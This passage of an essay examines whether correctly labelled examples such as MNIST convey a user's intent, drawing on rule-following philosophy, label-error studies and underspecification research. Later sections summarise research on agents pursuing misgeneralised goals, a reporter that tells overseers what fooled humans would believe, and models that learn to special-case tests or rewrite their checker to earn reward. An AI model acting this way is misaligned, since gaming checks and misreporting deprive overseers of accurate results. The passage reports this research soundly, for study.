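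People similarly disagree about photographs of objects, where studies have used many more readers per image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built the CIFAR-10H dataset by asking 2,571 people to sort 10,000 tiny colour photographs into ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per photograph. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that people were unanimous on only 35.7 percent of the photographs, while eight trained classifiers were unanimous on 83.5 percent. On 50.4 percent of the photographs, the classifiers were unanimous but the people were not.

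The 35.7 percent figure makes photographs look more ambiguous than they are, because it requires all 51 people to agree. If everyone clicked the wrong button 2 percent of the time, all 51 would agree on only $0.98^{51}$, or 35.7 percent, of perfectly clear photographs. But clicking errors can't be the whole explanation, since people who disagreed tended to choose a similar animal, such as a horse for a deer or a dog for a cat. And even a badly blurred photograph of a cat shows a real cat, much as an illegible digit was written by someone who meant a particular number.

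Researchers have treated such disagreement either as noise to remove or as information. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces the first approach to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) takes the second approach, arguing that persistent disagreement among experts often means that the concept itself is ambiguous, and that a classifier should learn the whole spread of answers.

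For digits, the second approach suggests a different ideal function, which returns the share of readers who would choose each label for an image. For one mark it might return 80 percent "4" and 20 percent "9". The clerk and the archivist could share this function and each apply Chow's rule with their own costs. It seems more likely to exist independently of any one user's purpose, although it still depends on which readers we include.

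### Kripke's sceptic

The difficulties so far concern unclear images, but the philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, raised a doubt that applies to clear ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with addition. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and when asked for 68 + 57 you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum you have done before fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what you meant.

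You can't answer the sceptic by saying that you had a general instruction in mind, since the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. Better evidence wouldn't help either, because the sceptic allows you perfect knowledge of your past behaviour and everything that has gone through your mind, and still asks which part of it picks out addition.

The same puzzle arises for a user who has labelled thousands of 3s. Those labels fit the ordinary rule, but they also fit a rule under which a mark that looks like a 3 is an 8 if its pixel values add up to 1,234,567, as long as no image labelled so far has had that total. A training set also fits both rules, and the developer can ask the user which one is right, but Kripke asks what makes the user's answer right.

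Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". That conclusion would undermine every other specification, including "the output must be in order" for a sorting program, so it gives no special reason to distrust the digit function. The replies to it are still useful because they differ in how many labels they can settle.

### Dispositions

One reply is that what a user means depends on what they are disposed to say. The user would call the mark with the unusual pixel total a 3 if they saw it, which rules out the strange rule.

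For addition, this reply has a *finitude problem*. Some numbers are too big for anyone to add, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum, and a version of quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Boghossian's answer that the glass could get there without changing its nature, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers.

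This problem largely doesn't arise for digit images. A person could look at any one of them with the brain they already have, even though nobody could look at all of them. The user's dispositions therefore cover the digit table much better than they cover addition.

A second objection is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say this answer is wrong, not that they mean a different function by "plus". Jared Warren proposes counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when a person is clear-headed. Critics reply that even a clear-headed person's answers could be mistakes about the function they mean.

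How much this matters depends on which function the user wants. The teacher wants to know what clear-headed readers see, so their reading is correct by definition. The bank wants to know what the customer meant, and those readers can all be wrong about that. They would all call the opening mark a 1, which is not what the customer meant.

Dispositions also fail to determine a label for some borderline images. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a person who had graded visibility in webcam images graded 232 of them again three months later and changed 54 percent of the exact labels. Most changes were small. Of the 161 images that received a visibility grade both times, 94 percent stayed within one grade. Digits have no neighbouring grades, so a person labelling digits would probably be more consistent. But they may have no settled disposition for a mark halfway between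 a 4 and a 9, and may call it a 4 on some days and a 9 on others.

### Communal practice

Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up the search for a fact about the individual that determines what they mean. On this account, we say that someone means addition when their answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple cases. Other philosophers accept that there are facts about meaning but think people can follow rules only because they have been trained in a shared practice.

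Either version works well for plain digits. Teachers, bank staff and postal workers often correct one another's readings, and anyone who followed the pixel-total rule would soon be corrected if such an image turned up. Practice could vary by region. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited readers in France, Germany and the United States because people there may write 1s and 7s differently, but found no notable regional differences in the labels.

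Appealing to a community's practice helps much less with strange images. No community has a custom for reading a 0 and a 7 drawn on top of each other. And when a community is split on how to read a mark, there is no agreement to settle its label.

David Lewis suggested that adding is a more natural way to go on than "quadding", whose definition needs an extra "or". If he is right, naturalness rules out the pixel-total rule without appealing to a community, though Boghossian doubts that any clear notion of naturalness covers mathematical functions. Naturalness doesn't settle whether a mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 should be called a 4 or a 9, since neither choice is obviously less natural.

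### What suitable readers would judge

A third approach is to say that a 3 simply *is* whatever suitable readers would judge to be a 3. Philosophers call a property *response-dependent* if it is defined in this way. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives a general schema, which for digits becomes:

> An image is a 3 if any reader of sort $B$, shown it under conditions $C$, would judge it to be a 3.

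The response-dependent account covers images that nobody has ever seen, including very odd ones. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) generated 720 images in which one neural network detected one digit and another network detected a different one. They mixed these with 100 ordinary MNIST images and asked 30 people to rate how likely each digit was to be present. People could give high ratings to several digits or to none, and no answer was treated as the correct one. Some of the images looked meaningless to people even though both networks confidently detected a digit. On the response-dependent account, those images have a definite label, X, and both networks were wrong.

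The word "any" in the schema requires unanimity. If suitable readers split between 3 and 5, the image is neither, so its label is X. But one eccentric reader could then turn a clear 3 into an X. If the user asks for 90 percent agreement instead, the threshold is again a choice that depends on how much each kind of error matters to the user.

The user also has to say who counts as a suitable reader, and "whoever labels digits correctly" would make the definition circular. In practice, researchers test people on clear cases and then trust them on the rest. Pavlovic and colleagues excluded anyone who misread one of three clean digits, and Wei and colleagues dropped 154 of their original 400 participants after similar checks. Testing this way avoids the circularity because everyone already agrees on the clear cases. But it doesn't settle whose label to use when readers who pass disagree, and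 Wei and colleagues found lasting differences among the participants they kept.

Familiarity with the handwriting also matters. In the occupation-code project, a transcriber read a code as 533 when it was 555. The tops of the 5s had shifted up and to the right, which people who didn't know the collection could easily miss. A teacher checking whether strangers can read a pupil's writing should prefer strangers as judges, while a bank should prefer people who know the customer's handwriting.

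Crispin Wright's version of response-dependence helps explain the disagreement between the bank and the teacher. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Wright calls a quality judgement-dependent when the judgements of a suitable subject determine the facts about it. Squareness is not judgement-dependent, because whether a figure has four equal sides and four right angles doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The digit readers see depends on their judgements, but they can only try to discover the digit the writer meant. Wright also argues that a person's own best judgement determines what they intend. If so, the intended digit depends on the writer's judgement, and a bank in doubt should telephone the customer.

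### Which labels are settled

If a user wants the readers' function, nearly every row of the table has a determined label. Almost all rows are images of static, which any suitable reader would label X, and the labels of plain digits are just as secure under any of the three replies to Kripke. But "I want a digit reader" doesn't by itself specify one function, because the other rows have a label only once the user has decided whether to follow writers or readers, which ones to follow, which outputs to allow, and how bad a rejection is.

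Even then, some rows have no settled label. Changing one pixel by one shade at a time can turn a clear 7 into static in at most 9,216 × 255 = 2,350,080 steps. At some step the label has to switch from 7 to X, though no reader could tell the images before and after it apart. It is hard to believe that anyone's intentions, or any community's practice, determines which step this is.

If the user knows the penalties for errors and rejections, the choice between answering and rejecting matters least for the images where Chow's rule leaves it least certain. With $c = 0.1$, an image whose best label is 89 percent likely has an expected loss of 0.11 if answered and 0.10 if rejected, so answering instead of rejecting adds only 0.01.

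Uncertainty about the costs is more serious. If a clerk doesn't know whether checking a form costs 0.05 or 0.2 of a misreading, the threshold could be 95 or 80 percent, and the clerk can't tell whether an image between those figures should be labeled with a digit or an X. If the true cost is 0.05, accepting a digit that is 81 percent likely costs 0.19 on average, nearly four times as much as checking it. More labels from careful readers won't settle such a case, because the missing information is about the clerk's office, not the image.

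## Do correctly labelled examples pass on the intent?

If the clerk has chosen a function and settled the costs, passing on the intent behind that choice still takes two steps. Somebody has to collect a sample whose labels agree with the function, and training has to produce a network that also agrees with it on other images. The proposer in the 2022 thread thought that these steps preserve most of the intent, allowing for imperfect training and generalisation failure.

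### Where the MNIST digits came from

In the late 1980s, the US Census Bureau wanted programs that could read handwritten census forms, and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for data to compare such programs. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, NIST collected forms from thousands of the bureau's field staff and from 500 high school students in Maryland. Each form had space for 130 digits, 13 of each from 0 to 9. NIST added the students to test programs on a new population, and the students' digits were significantly harder to read.

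The creators of MNIST closed this gap by mixing the two groups of writers in both sets. They put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, and added digits from Census staff to bring each set up to 60,000. They released only 10,000 of the test images. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the images back to their writers and reconstructed the missing ones from NIST's originals.

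By then researchers had spent about 25 years comparing programs on the same 10,000 images, so the recovered ones made a good fresh test. A standard network that misread 0.82 percent of the public images misread 1.08 percent of the recovered ones. The best program's error rate rose from 0.24 to 0.32 percent, and it was still the best. Published error rates therefore seem to have been slightly too low. Yadav and Bottou think a change in the data is far more dangerous than an overused test set. MNIST can't measure the effect of new kinds of writers, because its training and test images came from the same two groups of writers.

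### Whose labels they are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, say that an MNIST label is the digit that the form told the writer to copy, which would make it the writer's digit, as the bank wants. But Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1993), who worked at NIST, report in *Machine-assisted human classification of segmented characters for OCR testing and training* that people classified the students' digits with the help of a recognition program. NIST also describes its whole collection's labels as "hand checked". So at least some of MNIST's labels may record what a reader saw. This makes no difference for clear digits, but on unclear ones the labels don't consistently follow either the writers' function or the readers' function.

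The source of the labels also affects how well they carry over to a new office. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) ends with a dialogue between two imaginary students who disagree about where labels come from. One repeats an argument that in MNIST the writer's intention causes the pixels. The other replies that in most image classification, people look at the pixels and then produce the label. If labels are produced that way, an image should get the same label wherever similar people read it, and the network only has to handle new images. But if the writer's intention determines the label, the correct label for the same image can change from office to office.

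Northcutt and colleagues also looked for plain mistakes in the labels. Their program flagged 100 of the 10,000 test images as suspicious, and five people looked at each. For 15 images, fewer than three of the five saw the labelled digit. A majority saw the digit the program had suggested in 10 of these, and neither that digit nor the labelled one in three. The other two had no majority. These 15 images give an error rate of 0.15 percent, or a little more if the program missed some. At that rate, about 90 of the 60,000 training labels would be wrong.

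So few labelling errors hardly matter to a clerk, but they limit what the test can measure. The record accuracy on MNIST is 99.87 percent, which is 13 mistakes. A reader that agreed with the majority on the 10 correctable images would be marked wrong on all 10. Near the record, a higher score could mean that a reader recognizes digits better or just that it imitates the bad labels better.

Networks imitate wrong labels when there are enough of them. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Northcutt and colleagues found that at least 6 percent of the labels on the standard test images were wrong. They compared 34 networks on the 1,428 photographs for which people agreed on a correction. The network that ranked first on the original labels ranked 29th on the corrected ones, and the network that had ranked last rose to first. The reversal is probably exaggerated, because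 a close relative of the network that rose to first had flagged the suspicious photographs. Still, a network can learn a systematic mistake in the labels just as it learns what the user intended.

### From digits to whole numbers

The clerk wants correct amounts, and one wrong digit makes a wrong payment. If a reader gets 99 percent of digits right and its errors are independent, it gets all five digits of a number right with probability

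$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951,$$

so about one number in twenty is wrong.

But errors on one person's digits are not independent. Someone whose 7 looks like a 1 probably writes it that way every time. Suppose a reader makes no mistakes on nine writers out of ten and misreads a tenth of the digits from the rest. It still gets 99 percent of digits right overall, but it now gets 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 95.9 percent of five-digit numbers right. If it instead misread every digit from one writer in a hundred and none from the others, it would get 99 percent of numbers right. Clustered errors therefore raise the overall share of numbers read correctly, but they don't help the people with difficult handwriting, who have 41 percent of their numbers misread in the first example.

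The multi-digit benchmark, released in December 2025, tests programs on 10,000 ZIP codes (five-digit US postal codes), each assembled from digits by a single writer. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* reports results for several programs that read one digit at a time:

| Program | Wrong digits (MNIST) | Wrong ZIP codes if errors were independent | Wrong ZIP codes observed |
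|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.83% | 4.08% | 2.99% |
| Support vector machine (an older method) | 2.07% | 9.93% | 7.00% |

Both programs did better than independence predicts. Clustering would have this effect, but so would easier digits. The paper points out that ZIP codes contain the ten digits in different proportions from MNIST. Another likely reason the ZIP code digits would be easier is that students were only about 250 of their roughly 1,790 writers, but wrote half of the MNIST test digits. These results therefore can't show how much clustering matters.

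About half of the best network's wrong answers were real ZIP codes for other places, so checking against a list of valid codes wouldn't catch those mistakes. On the benchmark's 10,000 cheque amounts, the same network misread the fewest, 3.32 percent, but a smaller network that misread 4.60 percent made errors totalling less money. Choosing a network by its accuracy on digits, or even on whole amounts, could therefore cost a bank more.

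These results are consistent with the inheritance claim, because a reader that matched the right digit function perfectly would also get every amount right. But they show that a small shortfall on the specified task can become a larger shortfall on what the user cares about. A function that reads one image at a time also ignores useful context. In one of the benchmark's examples, the last digit of a number could be a 5 or a 9, but the same person wrote the 9 in the middle of the number differently, which makes 5 more likely.

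### How many functions fit the sample

*Underspecification* is the situation in which several different functions fit the training data equally well. With MNIST, "several" is a huge understatement. Let $N$ be the number of possible MNIST images, about $10^{1{,}888}$. A function can give each image any of ten labels, and the sample fixes the labels of 60,000 images. That leaves

$$10^{N - 60{,}000}$$

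functions that agree with the whole training set. Written out, this number would itself have about $10^{1{,}888}$ digits.

Most of these functions differ only on images of static that nobody will ever scan, but ignoring those images still leaves many possibilities. Any 100 new scans from the clerk's office can be labelled in $10^{100}$ ways, all compatible with a perfect score on the training set.

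A network of limited size can compute only some of these functions, but still very many. The network in the earlier example has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the training labels contain about 60,000 × 3.32 = 199,000 bits of information. If the settings were spread evenly over all the ways to label the training images, about $2^{15{,}800{,}000}$ of them would get every label right. This estimate is crude, since many settings compute the same function, but the labels clearly don't determine the network. Whether it classifies new digits well also depends on its inductive biases.

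A network can pick up unintended details from correctly labelled examples, and MNIST contains a small instance of this. A rounding error by its creators left the average digit half a pixel away from the centre of its image. Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set. The labels are the same in both cases, and no user wanted a digit reader whose accuracy depends on a half-pixel shift.

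### Colour instead of shape

Researchers have built versions of MNIST that make the wrong function especially easy to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST, in which the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other. In the test data, the colour matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

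A network with ordinary training got 87.4 percent right on the training data and 17.1 percent on the test data, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It had mostly learned to classify by colour. A network that saw only greyscale images got 73.0 percent on the test data, close to the 75 percent maximum for any network that classifies by shape.

The flipped labels make this a poor test of the inheritance claim, although people often cite it as a case of a network learning the wrong thing from good data. The target function, which depends only on the digit, agrees with 75 percent of the training labels, while colour agrees with 85 percent. Relying on colour therefore gave a lower average loss, so the fault lay in the sample. If the labels had been correct, shape would have predicted all of them and colour still only 85 percent, so only a network that used shape could have reached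 a perfect training score.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method, invariant risk minimisation, that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same in different parts of the training data. Since colour was more reliable in one half than in the other, the method should ignore it. It got 66.9 percent on the test data, a large improvement. However, *Fishr* (2021) notes that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, and the method has been hard to rely on. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried it on another coloured version of MNIST, where it did no better than ordinary training, while removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found further variants in which the practical version of the method fails. Anyone who knows that colour is irrelevant can convert the images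 to greyscale, but that knowledge is a part of the user's intent that the labels didn't include.

### Two halves that predict the same label

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes a cleaner experiment, in which every label was correct. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small colour photograph below it. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other always paired a 1 with a truck. A classifier could use either half to tell the classes apart, and the photographs alone were enough for 95.4 percent accuracy.

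To find out which half the networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference, but shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. As far as their answers showed, the networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, because telling a 0 from a 1 is so much easier. Two standard remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed images, didn't solve the problem.

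*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, labelling each example by its photograph. When the two halves no longer matched, the network's answers agreed with the digit about 99 percent of the time. So the preference for the simpler half was not limited to one easy pair of digits.

Two users could both supply the images in the original experiment, one wanting a digit reader and the other wanting to tell cars from trucks. Their labels would be identical, so training would give them identical networks, and only the first user would get what they wanted. The labels are correct for both intentions, so they can't show which one a user has. The proposer's reservation about generalisation covers the second user's failure, but that failure is a fall from near-perfect accuracy to guessing. Fresh test images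 from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two halves of each image would match there too.

The second user can fix this by adding images of trucks with a 0 above them, or by setting a separate requirement for such images, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would suggest. Both fixes depend on somebody noticing that the digits might matter. That is easy here because researchers added the digits on purpose, but it is harder when the irrelevant feature is a half-pixel misalignment.

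### Agents that pursue the wrong goal competently

A classifier that learns the wrong function returns wrong labels, but an agent that acts over many steps can do more damage. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that received correct feedback in training and then competently pursued a goal other than the intended one. Ramana Kumar, whose post started the 2022 exchange, was a co-author.

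In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, another bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following and its reward kept falling, even though it could observe the reward. For comparison, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck. Getting stuck was the better outcome, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the follower scored well below zero.

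They call the first kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. By their definition, it occurs when a system in a new situation still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also fitted the training. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want anything.

Another agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It had trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though it had never received any reward for them. Agents trained in 100-step episodes experienced what happens after the monsters are gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

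The same thing can happen without any reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten examples in which the model works out a sum with two unknown values by asking the user for each value and then answering. Asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Its instructions were to give the result once it knew all the values, but in every example a question came before the answer.

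These are generalisation failures, so the proposer had already allowed for them. But the sphere agent did worse than if it had learned nothing, whereas "imperfectly" suggests a small loss of quality, such as a digit reader misreading another 2 percent of scans. The paper doesn't show how often this happens because, by its own account, many of its examples were designed to show the failure.

One remedy they discuss is more varied training, which worked for the shield collector, but developers have to guess which variations will matter. Another is to keep many functions that fit the training data and ask a person whenever the functions disagree, much as a careful reader returns X. But a developer can't keep every function that fits. For any new image, some functions that fit MNIST would label it 0, others 1, and so on, so the system would ask about every image. It has to start with an assumption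 about which functions are plausible, and the labels don't supply one.

### When the labeller cannot tell the difference

The user with the cars and trucks could add examples that separate the two functions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for ARC, describes a case where the user can't. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts very well what the vault's cameras will show, which requires it to keep track of what is really happening inside. The owners want to train a second component, a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

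The reporter is trained on situations in which people can work out the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get every training example right. A *direct translator* finds what the system's own internal model implies about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the camera footage. The two agree whenever the person is right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

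The direct translator is like the bank reading a cheque, and the human simulator is like the teacher grading handwriting. But a bank can telephone its customer to check what was meant, whereas the vault's owners can't label the cases that matter most, because those are the ones in which they would be fooled. They could stage some thefts themselves and so know the right answer, but a capable system might foresee tricks that no person could stage or understand. A few labelling mistakes would also favour the human simulator, because it would fit the labels of people who had been fooled and the direct translator wouldn't.

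The report considers ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each, it looks for a conceivable case in which training would still produce the human simulator. This is deliberately pessimistic. A conceivable case isn't evidence that real training would produce a human simulator, and the report doesn't claim it is. But the argument does establish that correct labels on every question people can answer don't determine how the reporter answers the rest. The inheritance claim also allows for this, as a generalisation failure, but here the user can't measure the failure or correct it with more labels.

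### Correct programs with suspicious reasoning

A 2025 experiment, which Turner suggested and supervised, seems to go further. The researchers trained a language model only on correct answers, and afterwards it cheated more often on new problems of the same kind.

The task was to write short programs. Each problem came with a few tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by *special-casing*, or treating the wrong test's input as an exception. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but one test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0.

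The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it cheated in 28 percent of its responses. They sampled ten responses to each problem, kept honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats by using another language model and reading the answers themselves. This left 146 examples. When they trained the same model on these examples without the original instruction, it cheated significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in during training, cheating fell, as one would expect from honest examples.

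The results varied more with other models. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. For every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. A model can sometimes pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated text, but this normally requires the same underlying model, so it can't be the whole explanation for the effect in other models.

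The researchers had filtered the programs but not the reasoning that came before each one, and readers of the results quickly pointed to that reasoning. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noticed that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to get around the bad test, but then wrote an ordinary, correct program. One commenter thought the result would be only slightly surprising if most of the reasoning looked like this. In a random sample of ten examples, the researchers judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

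Another commenter compared the procedure to a known technique in which developers train a model on its own responses to a prompt so that it later behaves as if the prompt were still there. On that account, the instruction to cheat left traces in the reasoning, and the model learned from them. Several people suggested training on the programs alone, and one of them expected this to remove most of the effect. The researchers agreed that the test would be useful but had not run it, so the role of the reasoning remains likely but unproven.

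The labels were perfect only if we count the final program as the model's whole output. The loss scored every word, including the reasoning, and nobody who wanted honest programs would choose plans to get around a test as the ideal reasoning. If the target function covers everything the loss trains on, some of these examples didn't match it. So the experiment doesn't refute the inheritance claim, but it does show how easily a developer can believe the labels are correct when they are correct for only part of the output. A digit reader doesn't have this problem because its only output is the label.

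Turner took the result as support for the chisel view, since training had strengthened both the rewarded answers and the thinking that led to them. Some commenters objected that people had worried about systems doing well for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another made the more useful point that training on text that discusses cheating obviously makes such text more likely, but need not strengthen whatever internal computation first produced it. The chisel view requires that training strengthen that computation, and the experiment tests this much less well than it tests whether the text becomes more likely.

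### A few cheating examples and a flawed reward

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a few of the examples really are wrong. The task is to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that checks the solution, and it can edit both. It can solve the task honestly by writing a correct expression, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the checker to accept anything. During training, the model earns reward whenever the checker accepts its solution, while the researchers separately record whether the arithmetic is right.

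The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that the checker accepted, as a developer without a better test might do. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190 examples, without being asked to. They trained smaller models to imitate the whole collection, then trained them further with the checker's reward.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat from the reward without the examples, but several more did when these bad examples made up 1 percent of the data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from cheating in close to zero percent of its answers to 96.3 percent. It always rewrote the checker, whereas a smaller model that had discovered cheating without examples always changed the problem. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated after seeing the same examples, and some smaller models cheated less than 20 percent of the time.

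The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent. A language model judged which programs cheated, and its judgements matched people's only moderately to substantially, so these figures are less certain than those for the arithmetic task.

A developer can't judge the damage from the percentage of bad examples alone. An MNIST digit reader that copied every known labelling error would lose 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. If 1.2 percent of the labels were wrong at random, it might lose about 1 point. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the bad examples all demonstrated a strategy that worked on every problem, and the reward then favoured that strategy wherever honest arithmetic failed.

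This experiment breaks two conditions of the inheritance claim, because some examples were wrong and the reward did not score what the researchers wanted. To test what happens when only the reward is wrong, they removed the cheating examples and repeated the rest of the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same flawed checker. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Good examples had kept the model doing what the researchers intended, even though the reward didn't match that intent. This protection can't be general, since two models found the loophole without seeing any examples of cheating. It also requires someone to recognise the bad examples, which is easy when a short program can check the arithmetic.

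## Is it safe to minimise a loss built from the ideal function?

Good examples can stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward, as Countdown-Code showed. In the 2022 thread, Turner warned about the opposite case, where the loss comes from the ideal digit function and is as good as a loss can be. Turner said that some models that get every training image right would still be unsafe, and that a system that planned to keep the recorded loss low would be a catastrophe. To judge these two warnings, we need to know how the loss works and what is supposed to be minimising it.

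### From counting errors to cross-entropy

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of images the network gets wrong, although that is the obvious loss for a clerk who wants as few errors as possible. Suppose that on a scan of a 7 the network gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.3. If any weight changes slightly, "7" is still the top answer and the error count is still zero. If the two probabilities were swapped, the count would be one, and a slight change would leave it at one. The gradient is therefore zero except where two labels tie for the highest probability, where it is undefined.

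Cross-entropy changes smoothly instead. Let $z_j$ be the network's final score for label $j$. The network turns its scores into probabilities with the formula $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so the loss on this scan is

$$-\ln p_7 = -z_7 + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The slope of the last term with respect to $z_j$ is $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_j$ again. The term $-z_7$ subtracts 1 from the slope for "7" and does nothing to the others. This gives the rule that the first worked example relied on:

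$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. The gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for "7", 0.3 for "1", and about 0.011 for each of the other nine. These numbers add up to zero.

If a step of size 1 moved the scores directly, the score for "7" would rise by 0.4 and the score for "1" would fall by 0.3. The probability of "7" would rise from 0.60 to 0.74, and the loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.31. The network is right both before and after the step, so the number of errors would not change.

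The two losses also favour different answers when readers disagree. Suppose 70 percent of readers call a mark a 7 and 30 percent call it a 1. A network that gives "7" a probability of $q$ and "1" the rest has an average cross-entropy of

$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is about 0.61 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A network that puts 0.99 on "7" has an average loss of 1.39 nats. If we count errors instead, the best policy is to always answer "7", which is wrong 30 percent of the time, and reporting uncertainty does not lower the error rate. The clerk and the archivist need the 0.7 to apply Chow's rule, so cross-entropy preserves more of what they want.

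Minimising cross-entropy very hard can make even a digit reader overconfident. When each training image has one correct label, the loss approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit. A network that already gets every training image right can therefore keep lowering its loss by doubling its scores, which changes none of its answers but turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06. If the network gives a wrong answer on a new image a probability of 0.8, the clerk, who checks anything below 0.9, would check the form before the doubling but accept the error after it.

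### Fitting, searching and acting

Turner's first warning was that the digit function would not be safe to "optimize for", but people use "optimize" for very different processes. When a developer *fits* a network to labels, gradient descent changes the weights but not the images. When someone *searches* for a high-scoring input, the image changes and the network stays fixed. A system could also *act* in the world to lower a recorded number. The claim about interpolating models is about fitting, and the claim about the loss register is about acting.

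The claim about fitting is true of a plain digit classifier if a wrong payment counts as unsafe. Some functions that fit all of MNIST classify every 1 from the clerk's office as a 7, and others make mistakes only when a scan contains a particular speck of dust. But the classifier only outputs one of eleven labels, so the harm from a wrong label depends on what the office does with it. For example, a misread cheque costs money, but a misread dose on a prescription could kill someone.

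Turner made the claim for "sufficiently expressive" architectures. With such an architecture, one of the models that fit the training data might be a planner that reads digits correctly for now but has some other aim, and the labels can't rule this out. A digit classifier has few ways to pursue such an aim, because it is a fixed series of multiplications that ends in eleven numbers, and nobody has a reason to think that training on digits produces such a planner. Being unable to rule one out is a serious problem when the model is an agent with a bank account and an internet connection.

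Both versions of the warning depend on the sample being incomplete, so the claim about interpolating models is an objection to relying on a finite sample. It does not count against the view that the digit function captures what the clerk wants.

### Searching for images that fool the network

If somebody could search the digit function itself for an image with the label 7, they would find one that plainly shows a 7, however hard they searched. Golan and colleagues, however, searched a trained network and found images in which it confidently detected a digit but which looked meaningless to people. Other searches start from a real image and look for a tiny change that no person would notice but that makes the network give a different answer. Researchers call the resulting images *adversarial examples*.

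A common defence is to train the network to keep its answer constant under small changes. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the developer minimises the chance that some change $\Delta$ of at most a given size $\varepsilon$ produces an error:

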